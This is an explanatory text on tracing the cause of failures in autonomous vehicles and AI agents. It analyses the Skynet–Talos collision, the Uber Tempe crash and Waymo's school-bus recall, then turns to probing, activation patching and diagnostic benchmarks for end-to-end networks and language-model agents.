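Skynet reached the junction first, drove about two car lengths into it, stopped and reversed. It then moved forward and stopped again. Talos had been queuing behind the car that followed Skynet to supervise it, and now drove round to Skynet's left. Just as Talos turned right across Skynet's front to enter the next road, Skynet set off and the two collided. Both had only minor scrapes and finished the race.

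### Skynet's phantom obstacle

Skynet's software marked out each lane by drawing straight lines between the GPS points the organisers supplied. On a sharp bend, this cut off part of the real lane, and at this junction concrete barriers took up much of what remained. The planner would not produce a path outside the marked lane, so small changes in the measured shape of a barrier could make the turn seem impossible. Each time this happened, Skynet tapped its brakes.

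Then a larger error set off a longer chain of events:

1. The perceptual layer matched some sensor readings to the wrong object, and a phantom obstacle appeared in the lane. Skynet braked hard.
2. The phantom disappeared after about two seconds, but its effect on the planner lasted long enough for the planner to declare the lane blocked.
3. This started blockage recovery, a set of executive rules for getting a stuck car moving. Skynet reversed to line itself up for the turn again.
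4. Skynet still had not completed the turn, so the rules stayed at a raised level. On the next attempt, the planner ignored small obstacles.
5. Minor errors in the laser readings made the turn seem impossible again. The rules moved to their highest level and dropped the lane boundaries as a constraint.
6. The barriers still seemed to block the way. The rules did not allow a second reverse, which could have led to an endless loop, so Skynet started a timer and waited.
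7. A slight change in the readings made the path seem clear just as Talos pulled out to pass, and Skynet drove forward.

The recovery rules seem to have worked as their designers intended. They ran ten times in the six-hour race, and without them a phantom obstacle could have stranded the car. But they included no check for whether the original reason for the recovery had gone, so two seconds of bad perception led to several increasingly drastic steps.

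Skynet never changed its speed or heading in response to Talos, for several reasons. Its module for monitoring other vehicles ignored Talos because it was outside the marked lane, and its path planner ignored Talos because it was not yet in the way. The sensors on Skynet's sides scanned vertically, so they gave only a rough position for Talos and no speed. Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving obstacle one second before the collision and lost it half a second later, when it was too close to sense correctly.

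The rules no longer required Skynet to stay within the lane boundaries, but Skynet apparently still used those boundaries to decide which other vehicles mattered. A test that put a second car beside Skynet during the highest level of recovery could have exposed this.

### Talos and the 3.0 m/s threshold

Talos's obstacle detector sorted everything into static and moving obstacles, without identifying which were vehicles. It counted an object as moving only above 3.0 m/s. Skynet was moving at about 1.5 m/s, so it appeared as a cluster of static objects whose shape kept changing. The software marked a no-go area in front of moving obstacles but not static ones, so nothing kept Talos out of Skynet's path.

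The MIT team set the threshold high to limit false alarms. As Talos moved, a patch of wall that came into view through a gap could look like a car moving the other way. The team had also tried recognising vehicles directly, but gave this up after a test in June 2007 in which the software briefly lost track of a waiting car and then counted it as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn.

Other encounters in the race show the effect of the threshold. An hour and a half before it hit Skynet, Talos collided with a car called Caroline, which was creeping forward but which Talos also treated as static. Talos made the same error later when it turned across the path of a slow-moving car called Ben, but Ben stopped and there was no collision. The outcome of the error therefore depended partly on what the other car did. When a faster car called Odin cut in front, Talos braked and swerved out of the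 way.

Talos was beside Skynet only because of a separate bug. Its mapping software removed the narrow strips left between neighbouring lanes, but kept doing so after two lanes had merged into one. This made the remaining lane 3 metres too wide, and Talos used the extra room to pass the supervising car. The bug deserves more attention than Fletcher and colleagues give it. They describe it as a gap in test coverage that "holds little to analyze further", but by their own account Talos would have stayed in the queue without it.

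Talos ran out of feasible paths 0.55 seconds before the collision. Its emergency plan was to brake while keeping the steering from the last feasible path, which turned towards Skynet to get into the correct lane. The road was one-way, so crossing the lane boundary on the left would not have put Talos in oncoming traffic. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that an emergency plan should relax lane constraints and concentrate on avoiding a collision.

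### What each team would have concluded alone

The two logs describe the same events very differently:

| Event | In Skynet's log | In Talos's log |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet stops and reverses | An obstacle appears, then the lane is blocked | An obstacle moves onto the point Talos is heading for |
| Talos pulls alongside | No moving vehicle that affects the plan | A gap between static objects and the edge of the lane |
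| Skynet sets off | The path is clear again | The static objects change shape and the gap narrows |
| The last second | A moving vehicle appears on the left | No feasible path remains |

With only Skynet's log, the Cornell team could have concluded that a phantom obstacle had delayed their car and that another car had then cut in front of it. They would probably have repaired the obstacle tracking and the lane boundaries. They could not have known that Talos's software had treated Skynet as a static object.

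The MIT team could have concluded from Talos's log alone that their car was passing an obstacle safely until the obstacle moved. They would probably have fixed the lane width and looked again at the speed threshold. They could not have learned from the log why Skynet had reversed, or that it was ignoring Talos.

Both explanations would have been accurate but incomplete. Fletcher and colleagues judge that Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still, and would have yielded if Skynet had been moving faster than 3 m/s. The collision therefore seems to have required faults in both cars, like the paired delays described earlier. These judgments come from reading the logs rather than rerunning the collision. Testing them would require a simulator that ran both cars' software together, since each car's movements changed what the other sensed.

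Even the joint investigation gave little weight to the executive layer. Its final list of seven contributing factors covers perception, lane boundaries and the anticipation of other cars' movements. The list omits the blockage-recovery rules, although the paper describes in detail how they turned a brief error into a reversal and a second attempt at the turn.

### Tempe, from 5.6 seconds before impact

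At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator was in the driver's seat.

This timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with a column added for the layers. In that column, forecasts count as planning.

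| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Perceptual |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Lidar classifies her as "other"; forecast: stationary | Perceptual, planning |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Changes to "vehicle"; forecast: stationary | Perceptual, planning |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Still "vehicle"; forecast: driving along the next lane | Planning |
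| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; the forecast alternates too | Perceptual, planning |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Changes to "bicycle"; forecast: stationary | Perceptual, planning |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Still "bicycle"; forecast: riding along the next lane | Planning |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her | Perceptual, planning |
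| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering round is no longer possible, and action suppression begins | Perceptual, planning, executive |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Suppression ends; an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Executive |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel | Human operator |

The changing labels affected the software's forecasts. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software normally combined an object's past positions with a goal that suited its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. When the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

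The sensors detected the woman 4.4 seconds before the software recognised the emergency. At a normal walking pace of about 1.4 m/s, she would have covered roughly 6 metres in that time. The sensors recorded her movement, but the software treated her as a new object each time it changed her label, so it never combined her positions into the path of a person crossing the road.

### Design choices and malfunctions

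The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The brakes were also in good condition, and the car could have slowed at 0.92 *g* (about 9 m/s²) on that road. The procedural layer could have braked hard but never received a command to do so.

The wrong and changing labels were errors in the perceptual layer. The NTSB does not identify their cause, which could have been the training, the way the software combined sensor data, or something else. Most of what followed was the result of deliberate design. Uber's engineers had chosen to discard an object's history when its label changed, and had not designed the software to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside crosswalks. Coverage measurements would not have revealed that omission, because they do not detect missing rules.

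Uber also added action suppression deliberately, to prevent violent braking for false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software withheld that braking for one second. During that second it could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. However, the software did not alert the operator when the second began.

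If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only when this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even when braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The record shows that misclassification, a wrong forecast and reliance on the human driver all occurred in this crash, though early speculators had proposed them as alternative explanations.

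### Would removing the suppression have prevented the impact?

When suppression began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and had 1.2 seconds left. At a steady speed, it would cover about 23 metres in that time. (The car was already slowing slightly for a turn, so the actual distance was nearer 22 metres.)

The distance a car needs to stop is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², the car needed about 26.6 metres. It could not have stopped in time even if the brakes had reached that limit instantly.

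They could not have reached it instantly, because the 5 m/s³ limit made braking build up gradually. Getting from zero to 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. The rule against braking only to soften an impact would also still have applied. Removing these restrictions one after another gives these approximate results:

| Change at 1.2 seconds before impact | Result |
|---|---|
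| Remove suppression only | The alert and gradual slowdown start a second earlier; the car still hits her |
| Also allow braking to soften an impact | Impact at about 34 mph |
| Also let braking build up instantly | Impact at about 16 mph |
| Also allow full braking at 0.92 *g* | The car stops about 2 metres short |

The last result is optimistic, because a delay of a tenth of a second in the brakes would use up those 2 metres. The calculation also ignores the woman's movement. In the third row, the car would have arrived about half a second later, and she might have walked another 0.7 metres, so a near miss is possible. In the first two rows, the car's arrival is delayed too little to matter much.

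An earlier forecast would have helped far more. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either of Uber's limits. If the planning layer had forecast then that the "bicycle" would cross the road, the car could have stopped even with the wrong label. The forecast is therefore more likely than the suppression to have been the decisive error. But the labels contributed too, because their changes had repeatedly erased the history that a better forecast needed.

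### Why Uber's re-simulation can't apportion the cause

After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It forecast that she would cross and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber reported that this would have prevented the crash.

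That conclusion is reasonable, given how much room the car would have had. But the new software differed from the old in many ways. It kept an object's history when its label changed and treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. It had no action suppression, could brake to soften an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. The NTSB says it also included "other changes" but does not list them in its report.

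The re-simulation shows that the whole package worked, but not which parts were necessary. With braking under way 4 seconds before impact, the car would probably never have reached an emergency, so the run is weak evidence about the new emergency rules. The listed changes also don't explain why the software now recognised a pedestrian when the old version never had. An improved classifier among the unlisted changes seems the most likely reason. If the label then stayed the same, keeping an object's history when its label changes would have made no difference either.

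To work out how much each flaw contributed, Uber would have had to start with the old software and make four changes, separately and in every combination: keeping the history, adding the crossing goal, removing the suppression and relaxing the braking rules. That makes 16 versions, including the original. Each would have to run in a closed loop once the car braked.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo ran a more specific simulation of its system, with 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

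In the 17 cases, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. But Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, found on a test track that a standard car of the same model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. These results are good evidence that a working backup would have helped, but they can't show which part of Uber's software was most at fault.

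### The operator and the company

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. Investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

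Uber's design gave part of the executive layer's job to the operator, who was supposed to decide whether an emergency was real and brake if it was. A test of the software alone would have left out that part of the decision process. Even an attentive operator would have had to notice the danger without help, because the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and too little protection against the loss of attention that automation can cause. In autumn 2017, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. It filmed the operators but checked the recordings infrequently, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

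Uber also knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to watch for such pedestrians. The missing goal in the software was therefore a foreseeable risk, and the NTSB criticised Uber for not managing it. The NTSB found that the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed to the collision.

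The NTSB's findings cover the software and the company as well as the operator, and the agency states that it does not assign fault or blame. A development team that read only the probable cause might replace the operator and leave the software unchanged. After the crash, Uber changed the software, restored the second operator, added a system to monitor the driver's attention and set up a separate safety department.

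### Waymo's school-bus recall

In a more recent case, an old rule began to cause trouble after engineers changed another part of the software. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove past while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo's account appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

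Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on.

In the terms used here, a change in the planning layer triggered the failure. An older rule in the executive layer, about when to hold or proceed, then turned the new prediction into the wrong action. Waymo changed the rule's priority so that staying stopped for a school bus now comes before keeping out of another vehicle's way. Fixing the rule was sensible because a car should wait for the bus even when the prediction is wrong. A tester who blamed only the latest change might have restored the old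 prediction method and left the faulty priority in place.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the failure between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. There were probably more failures than citations, but ordinary test driving would still be a slow way to find this one. Repeating tests with stopped school buses after every change to prediction would be much more efficient.

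Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a violation in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

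The immediate error here was different from the one Waymo had repaired, although the two failures look alike from outside. Describing the scene is perceptual work, and a person had done it incorrectly. Driving on was a reasonable response to the false description, so another change to the priority rule would probably not have helped. Investigators would need to examine what the assistant could see and why the software needed the assistant's input.

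In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). NHTSA intends to assess the repair and determine what caused the later incidents. It will have to treat these as separate questions, because the repair could have worked as intended and still not have prevented the incident in Austin.

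## Attribute failures inside a single network

When one trained network does the work of several layers, a tester can no longer read what one layer passes to the next or replace it with a correct value. Shaw and colleagues excluded end-to-end systems from their review partly because many debugging methods assume access to internal modules.

The tester can still record every number the network computes, but nobody assigned those numbers a meaning. The network does have layers in the sense of successive rows of neurons, but nothing guarantees that the early rows handle perception and the later ones handle planning.

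### Does "perceptual fault" still mean anything?

Suppose a car driven by an end-to-end network fails to brake at night for a pedestrian in dark clothing, and the network's internal values respond only weakly to the person. One tester concludes from these values that the network failed to detect the pedestrian, while another concludes from the same values that it detected the pedestrian but gave the evidence too little weight.

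This is a reason to drop the term "fault". A fault is a defect measured against what a part should do, and training only rewarded good driving at the end, without specifying what the middle of the network should contain. The choice of term may not affect the repair, since the team will probably retrain the whole network on more night-time crossings either way.

The argument for keeping the term "layer" is that a layer is defined by its job, which the network must still do somewhere. If a street with a pedestrian and the same street without one produce identical internal values, the fault is perceptual, because no change to the later part of the network could make the car brake only when the pedestrian is present. If the values differ strongly but the path stays the same, the fault is in planning, because the network had the information and did not act on it.

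The second view is more useful because it gives testers something to measure, and it also affects which data they collect. A network that fails to detect people in dark clothing needs more images of them or a better camera, while one that detects people but doesn't respond to them needs more examples of drivers responding. But the weak response in the first example falls between these two cases, and there may be no fact about which layer failed.

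### Correct detections that the plan ignores

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve end-to-end driving networks, including UniAD, which outputs detected objects and forecasts as well as a planned path. If a car running UniAD hits a pedestrian who was on the object list, that doesn't necessarily mean that perception worked and planning failed.

That conclusion holds only if the path depends on the list. In some designs, the network computes both from the same internal values, on separate branches. The list can then be correct about the pedestrian even though the branch that computes the path no longer carries that information. A pedestrian missing from the list may also still have influenced the path.

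The tester should first check the design to see what the path is computed from. If the planning part reads the list of detected objects, the tester can delete the pedestrian's entry or move it into the next lane, then rerun that part. If the path stays the same, the entry had no effect in this scene. If the list is on a side branch that the planning part doesn't read, editing it cannot change the path, so the test is meaningless.

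A network may detect objects without using them to plan. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) found that networks trained on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, relied too heavily on the car's own motion, a problem Guan and colleagues warn about. Ma and colleagues cite a figure that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows driving straight ahead. In those scenes, continuing at the same speed is usually right, whatever objects the network detects.

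### Probes find information, used or not

When a network has no readable outputs, the tester can train a probe, a small model that predicts a fact about the scene, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, from the network's internal values. The tester records those values for thousands of images with known answers, trains the probe on some of them without changing the driving network, and checks it on the rest.

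A tiny made-up network shows what a probe can establish. It has two internal values. *P* is 0 with no pedestrian ahead, 1 with a pedestrian in a dim image and 2 with a pedestrian in a clear one. *S* is 1 if the car is already slowing down and 0 if it isn't. The network computes a score,

*B* = *P* + 3*S*

and brakes if *B* is at least 3.

A probe on *P* would detect the pedestrian every time, since *P* is above zero whenever one is there. But if the car is not already slowing, the score is at most 2 and the car drives on. The network uses *P* to compute the score, but not strongly enough to affect the decision.

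The same caution applies to larger networks. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) removed particular kinds of information from a language model's internal values and measured how much its predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on that property.

A probe can also succeed without finding what the tester was looking for. If most pedestrians in the recordings are at crosswalks, the probe may have learned to detect crosswalks, so the tester should check it on people crossing elsewhere. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Plain accuracy is also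 a bad measure, because if 5% of images contain a pedestrian, a probe that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate.

A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the pedestrian's position is missing, because the network may store it in a form too complicated for that probe to read.

### Copy values from a successful run into a failing one

Activation patching tests whether internal values affect the decision. (The name is confusing, because engineers also "patch" a network when they change its weights to repair it. Activation patching leaves the weights alone and changes the values in a single run.) In the small network, it works like this:

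1. The tester records a successful run. The image is clear and the car is already slowing, so *P* = 2, *S* = 1 and *B* = 5. The car brakes.
2. The tester records a failing run. The image is dim and the car is not slowing, so *P* = 1, *S* = 0 and *B* = 1. The car does not brake.
3. The tester reruns the failing case with *P* copied from the successful run. Now *B* = 2 + 0 = 2, and the car still does not brake.
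4. The tester restores *P* and copies *S* instead. Now *B* = 1 + 3 = 4, and the car brakes.

A common way to report the result is the share of the difference that each patch recovers:

(patched score − failing score) / (successful score − failing score)

For *P* this is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%, and for *S* it is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 75%.

The fault is in the formula for *B*, which gives too little weight to the pedestrian and too much to the car's own slowing. Patching identified *S* as the value that carried most of the difference between the two runs, but *S* was correct in both, since the car was slowing in one and not in the other.

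The runs caused the confusion because they differed in two ways at once. A better pair would differ only in the suspected cause. If the tester keeps the car at a steady speed and changes only the image, the score is 1 with the dim image and 2 with the clear one. The car fails to brake in both runs, so the tester has no successful run to copy from. The comparison still shows that the dim image alone does not explain the failure.

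Real networks add difficulties that a two-value example doesn't show. The tester usually has to patch hundreds or thousands of values together, which may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. If several parts carry the same information, patching any one of them changes little, so all of them look unimportant. The place where a patch works may also be a poor place to make a repair. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on facts stored in language models and found that knowing where patching had the largest effect was almost no help in choosing which weights to edit.

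Activation patching is still the closest equivalent in an end-to-end system to a substitution test between modules. But the tester substitutes a value that happened to accompany a success, rather than the known correct value used when testing a modular car.

### Change the input to expose a misleading cue

The tester can learn what is wrong with the small network without looking inside it. Two features of the scene matter, so there are four combinations to try:

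| | Car already slowing | Car at steady speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view | *B* = 5, brakes | *B* = 2, does not brake |
| No pedestrian | *B* = 3, brakes | *B* = 0, does not brake |

The car brakes when it is already slowing and never otherwise, whether or not anyone is in the road. If a tester had tried only the top left and bottom right cells, the car would have appeared to brake for pedestrians and drive on when the road was clear.

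Researchers call this causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes it in networks that learn by copying a human expert. In its example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the recorded driver's braking very well. On the road, the light only comes on after the network has braked, so the network never starts braking. A network with the dashboard hidden has to learn from the road ahead. The researchers produced the same effect in video games by drawing the player's previous action on the screen, and networks that saw it played worse.

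The car's own speed and recent movement can mislead a network in the same way as the dashboard light. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested newer vision-language models that plan a car's path. Removing the navigation instructions and the data on the car's own motion sharply lowered their planning scores.

That result shows heavy reliance but not necessarily confusion, since any driver needs to know how fast the car is going and where to turn. To show that the reliance is a fault, the tester has to find a scene where the cue suggests the wrong action, such as a car moving at a steady speed with a pedestrian ahead, and see whether the network follows the cue or responds to the pedestrian.

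Edited inputs can also mislead. If software erases a pedestrian from an image and leaves a smudge, the network may be reacting to the smudge rather than the pedestrian's absence. A simulator avoids this by rendering the scene again without the pedestrian, although its images may differ from real ones in other ways.

### Whether a stated reason determines the action

Some driving and robot models now write out their reasoning before they act. A car might write "a pedestrian is crossing from the left, so I should stop", then output a path that stops. This appears to restore, in plain English, the missing handover between perception and planning. A tester could blame perception if the sentence omits the pedestrian, or planning if it mentions the pedestrian and the car drives on.

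This works only if the sentence influences the path, which *More Than Meets the Eye?* also tested. Its researchers built a set of driving questions with written reasoning that matched the correct plan, and trained models on it in two common ways. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing the car's motion and navigation data lowered them sharply. The models also attended mostly to that data while planning. The researchers propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the plan does not depend on it.

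Results from robot experiments are more mixed. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) compared several explanations for why robots perform better when they learn to reason in words. Learning to write the reasoning improved the models' internal values, and reading it back helped them choose actions. But the paper also tested versions that did not write out their reasoning while working. These outperformed ordinary robot models and, because they skipped the writing, ran about three times as fast as the standard reasoning approach. So when training on reasoning improves a robot, the sentences it writes while working may contribute little to the improvement.

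Developers can train a model so that its written reasoning matches its actions. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved the consistency between its driving model's reasoning and actions by 37%. This makes the reasoning a more useful description of what the car is about to do. It is weaker evidence of why the car does it, since a model could learn to write a reason that suits a path it would have chosen anyway.

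A tester can examine a particular decision by editing the sentence and letting the model continue. Suppose the original run stopped for a pedestrian:

| Sentence before the path | Car's response | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "The road is clear, so I should continue" | Still stops | The sentence did not control this decision |
| "The road is clear, so I should continue" | Drives on | The sentence can control the decision |
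| No sentence | Still stops | The image and other inputs were enough |

The same car can show both of the last two results, stopping without any reasoning but failing to stop when given a false sentence. A tester who tried only the false sentence might wrongly conclude that the original sentence, which was merely consistent with the stop, had caused it.

If editing the sentence does change the action, a wrong sentence is a plausible cause of a failure. The tester would still have to check the image and the internal values to find out why the model wrote it. For example, the model could have written "The road is clear" because it missed a pedestrian or because the car was moving at a steady speed.

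### What CorrectAD's crash labels describe

Because these methods are hard to interpret, it is appealing to have another AI model diagnose the crash. CorrectAD, a system built by Ma and colleagues, does this to determine what new training data a driving network needs. It classifies the cause of each crash as foreground, background or weather.

The categories come from explanations of 27 crashes. Experts wrote ten explanations for each crash, and the best three were chosen by vote. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted keywords from the chosen explanations. Software merged these into 32 keywords and grouped them into three clusters, which GPT-4o then named.

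To classify a new crash, the researchers give GPT-4o the views from six cameras with the planned path. They prompt it to "simulate the decision-making process" of the planner and judge whether each category was responsible. It answers three times with a confidence score, and if the score passes 0.8, they prompt it for the specific cause. Another model turns that cause into a request for data, such as dimly lit roads with blurred markings. A video generator then produces matching scenes, and the researchers retrain the driving network on them.

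"Weather" describes the circumstances of a crash. It does not identify a layer, because rain could lead to a collision in several ways:

| What happened in the rain | Layer | CorrectAD's label |
|---|---|---|
| Drops on the lens hid the car ahead | Perceptual | Weather |
| The network registered the car but forecast that it would speed up | Planning | Weather |
| The network forecast correctly but planned too short a gap for a wet road | Planning | Weather |

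GPT-4o cannot tell these three apart from the street and the path alone, since they could look alike. According to the paper's main text, the pictures also show the network's detections and forecasts, which would help. But the prompts still ask for one of the same three labels.

The paper counts a "crash" when the planned path would have brought the car too close to another object's recorded position. No car drove the path, so none could have lost control. Yet for one crash in the rain, the paper prints the experts' explanation beside two from GPT-4o, and all three make the plausible but wrong claim that the car lost control on a slippery road. Ma and colleagues scored GPT-4o by how closely its wording matched the experts', and their step-by-step prompts reduced the average distance from 4.72 to 3.49. In this example, matching the experts more closely would have meant repeating their mistake.

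The labels do seem to help choose training data. The average collision rate was 0.31% with generated videos alone and 0.19% when the crashes were also analyzed. This is a reasonable use for the labels, because the team doesn't need to know whether detection, forecasting or planning was at fault if extra rainy scenes could improve all three. But because those scenes could improve all three, the lower collision rate can't confirm that the diagnosis was right.

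The paper's headline claim that CorrectAD corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes is also hard to reconcile with its own counts. In its case study, UniAD's failures fell by 36%, from 22 to 14, after three rounds of retraining. Four of the 14 were new, and the other ten were left over from the previous round's 16. Ten is 62.5% of 16, so the claimed repair rate matches the share of those failures that the last round did *not* fix.

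### Why 73% of wrong answers count as visual

A benchmark can try to attribute failures through its questions instead. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects another 23%.

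The mix of questions explains only part of that share. Rojas gives 316 questions with an image and 228 with text only. If visual errors happen only on questions with an image, those questions made up 58% of the total but produced at least 73% of the wrong answers. That would be at least 1.9 times as many wrong answers per question as on the text-only questions.

The benchmark's early set of 500 questions mixed several skills together. To make failures diagnostic, the researchers divided the skills more finely and wrote each new starting question to test one of them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 73% therefore describes mistakes on questions chosen because a model had got them wrong, and the share in everyday use could be quite different.

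Even a narrow question can need several steps. In one of the published examples, the model has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order. To do this, it must read the words, find each third letter, identify its colour and keep the list in order. A wrong colour could mean that the model misread the colour or picked the wrong letter. Asking for the words, the third letters and the colours in separate questions would help locate the mistake.

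The benchmark's main finding also makes it less clear that the models could not see the answer. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and with four tries allowed they reached 100% by the benchmark's measure for families of four related questions. They averaged 85.8% when they had to get every question in a family right every time. In a typical model of this kind, the values computed from an image are essentially the same on every try, and the answers differ because of random choices made as the model writes. If the model sometimes counts four mugs and sometimes five, the image values may be ambiguous between the two, which could reasonably count as a perceptual fault, or the model may be using clear values unreliably. A correct answer could also be a lucky guess.

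Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped models far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This supports the perceptual explanation, because more reasoning should have helped more if the models had the necessary information and were merely careless. But a model that starts from a wrong description of the picture may just reason at length from the same mistake. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models also had no code tools, so they could not write a program to enlarge part of an image and look again. A test that supplied an enlarged image would separate poor resolution from poor reasoning better than extra thinking time does.

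The share of errors attributed to perception also depends on how broadly researchers define it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of what people infer from a scene at a glance, sorted 8,573 failed first attempts into eleven causes. It attributes 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. Its broad definition of perception includes judging scale and orientation. When five or more models failed the same question, a median of 80% of them failed for the same cause, so the pattern does not come from one badly trained model.

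One question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a small aircraft in a hangar and asks whether the people around it are visitors or crew. The paper explains that the aircraft's open access panels show they are crew. Three leading models each answered "visitors" on all three attempts. They may have missed the open panels, or detected them without inferring that the people were crew. A tester could ask each model whether the panels are open. If a model answers "no" even when asked directly, the fault is probably perceptual. A "yes" is less informative, because the question may have directed the model to a detail it didn't use in its first answer.

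## Attribute failures in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model leaves a more readable trace than an end-to-end driving network, because most of what passes between its parts is text. But its failures can begin in more places. A single failed task may involve a model, a scaffold, several tools and a website, as well as a separate program that decides whether the result is correct.

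### Five places where a failure can start

| Origin | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It has the right table but misreads a row | Repeat the step several times with only the input it needs |
| Scaffold | The control code drops an early instruction to save space | Keep the model and change the scaffold |
| Tool | A browser returns an empty summary for every PDF | Call the tool directly with the same request |
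| Environment | A website the task depends on is down | Carry out a known solution by hand in the same environment |
| Grader | A test accepts only one of several correct answers | Submit different answers that are known to be correct |

If the environment or the grader is faulty, changing the agent is the wrong repair, because neither is a layer of the agent.

An agent's scaffold can make a large difference to its score. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the 100% score. The comparison works like a substitution test because the model was the same on both setups, so the 29.7 points it missed on the standard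 setup can't be blamed on the model alone.

That doesn't make the standard setup defective. An adapted setup might handle tasks, such as keeping notes, that the standard one leaves to the model. A model that needs this help has a weakness too. To find out which adaptation mattered, a tester would have to add the adaptations separately and in combination.

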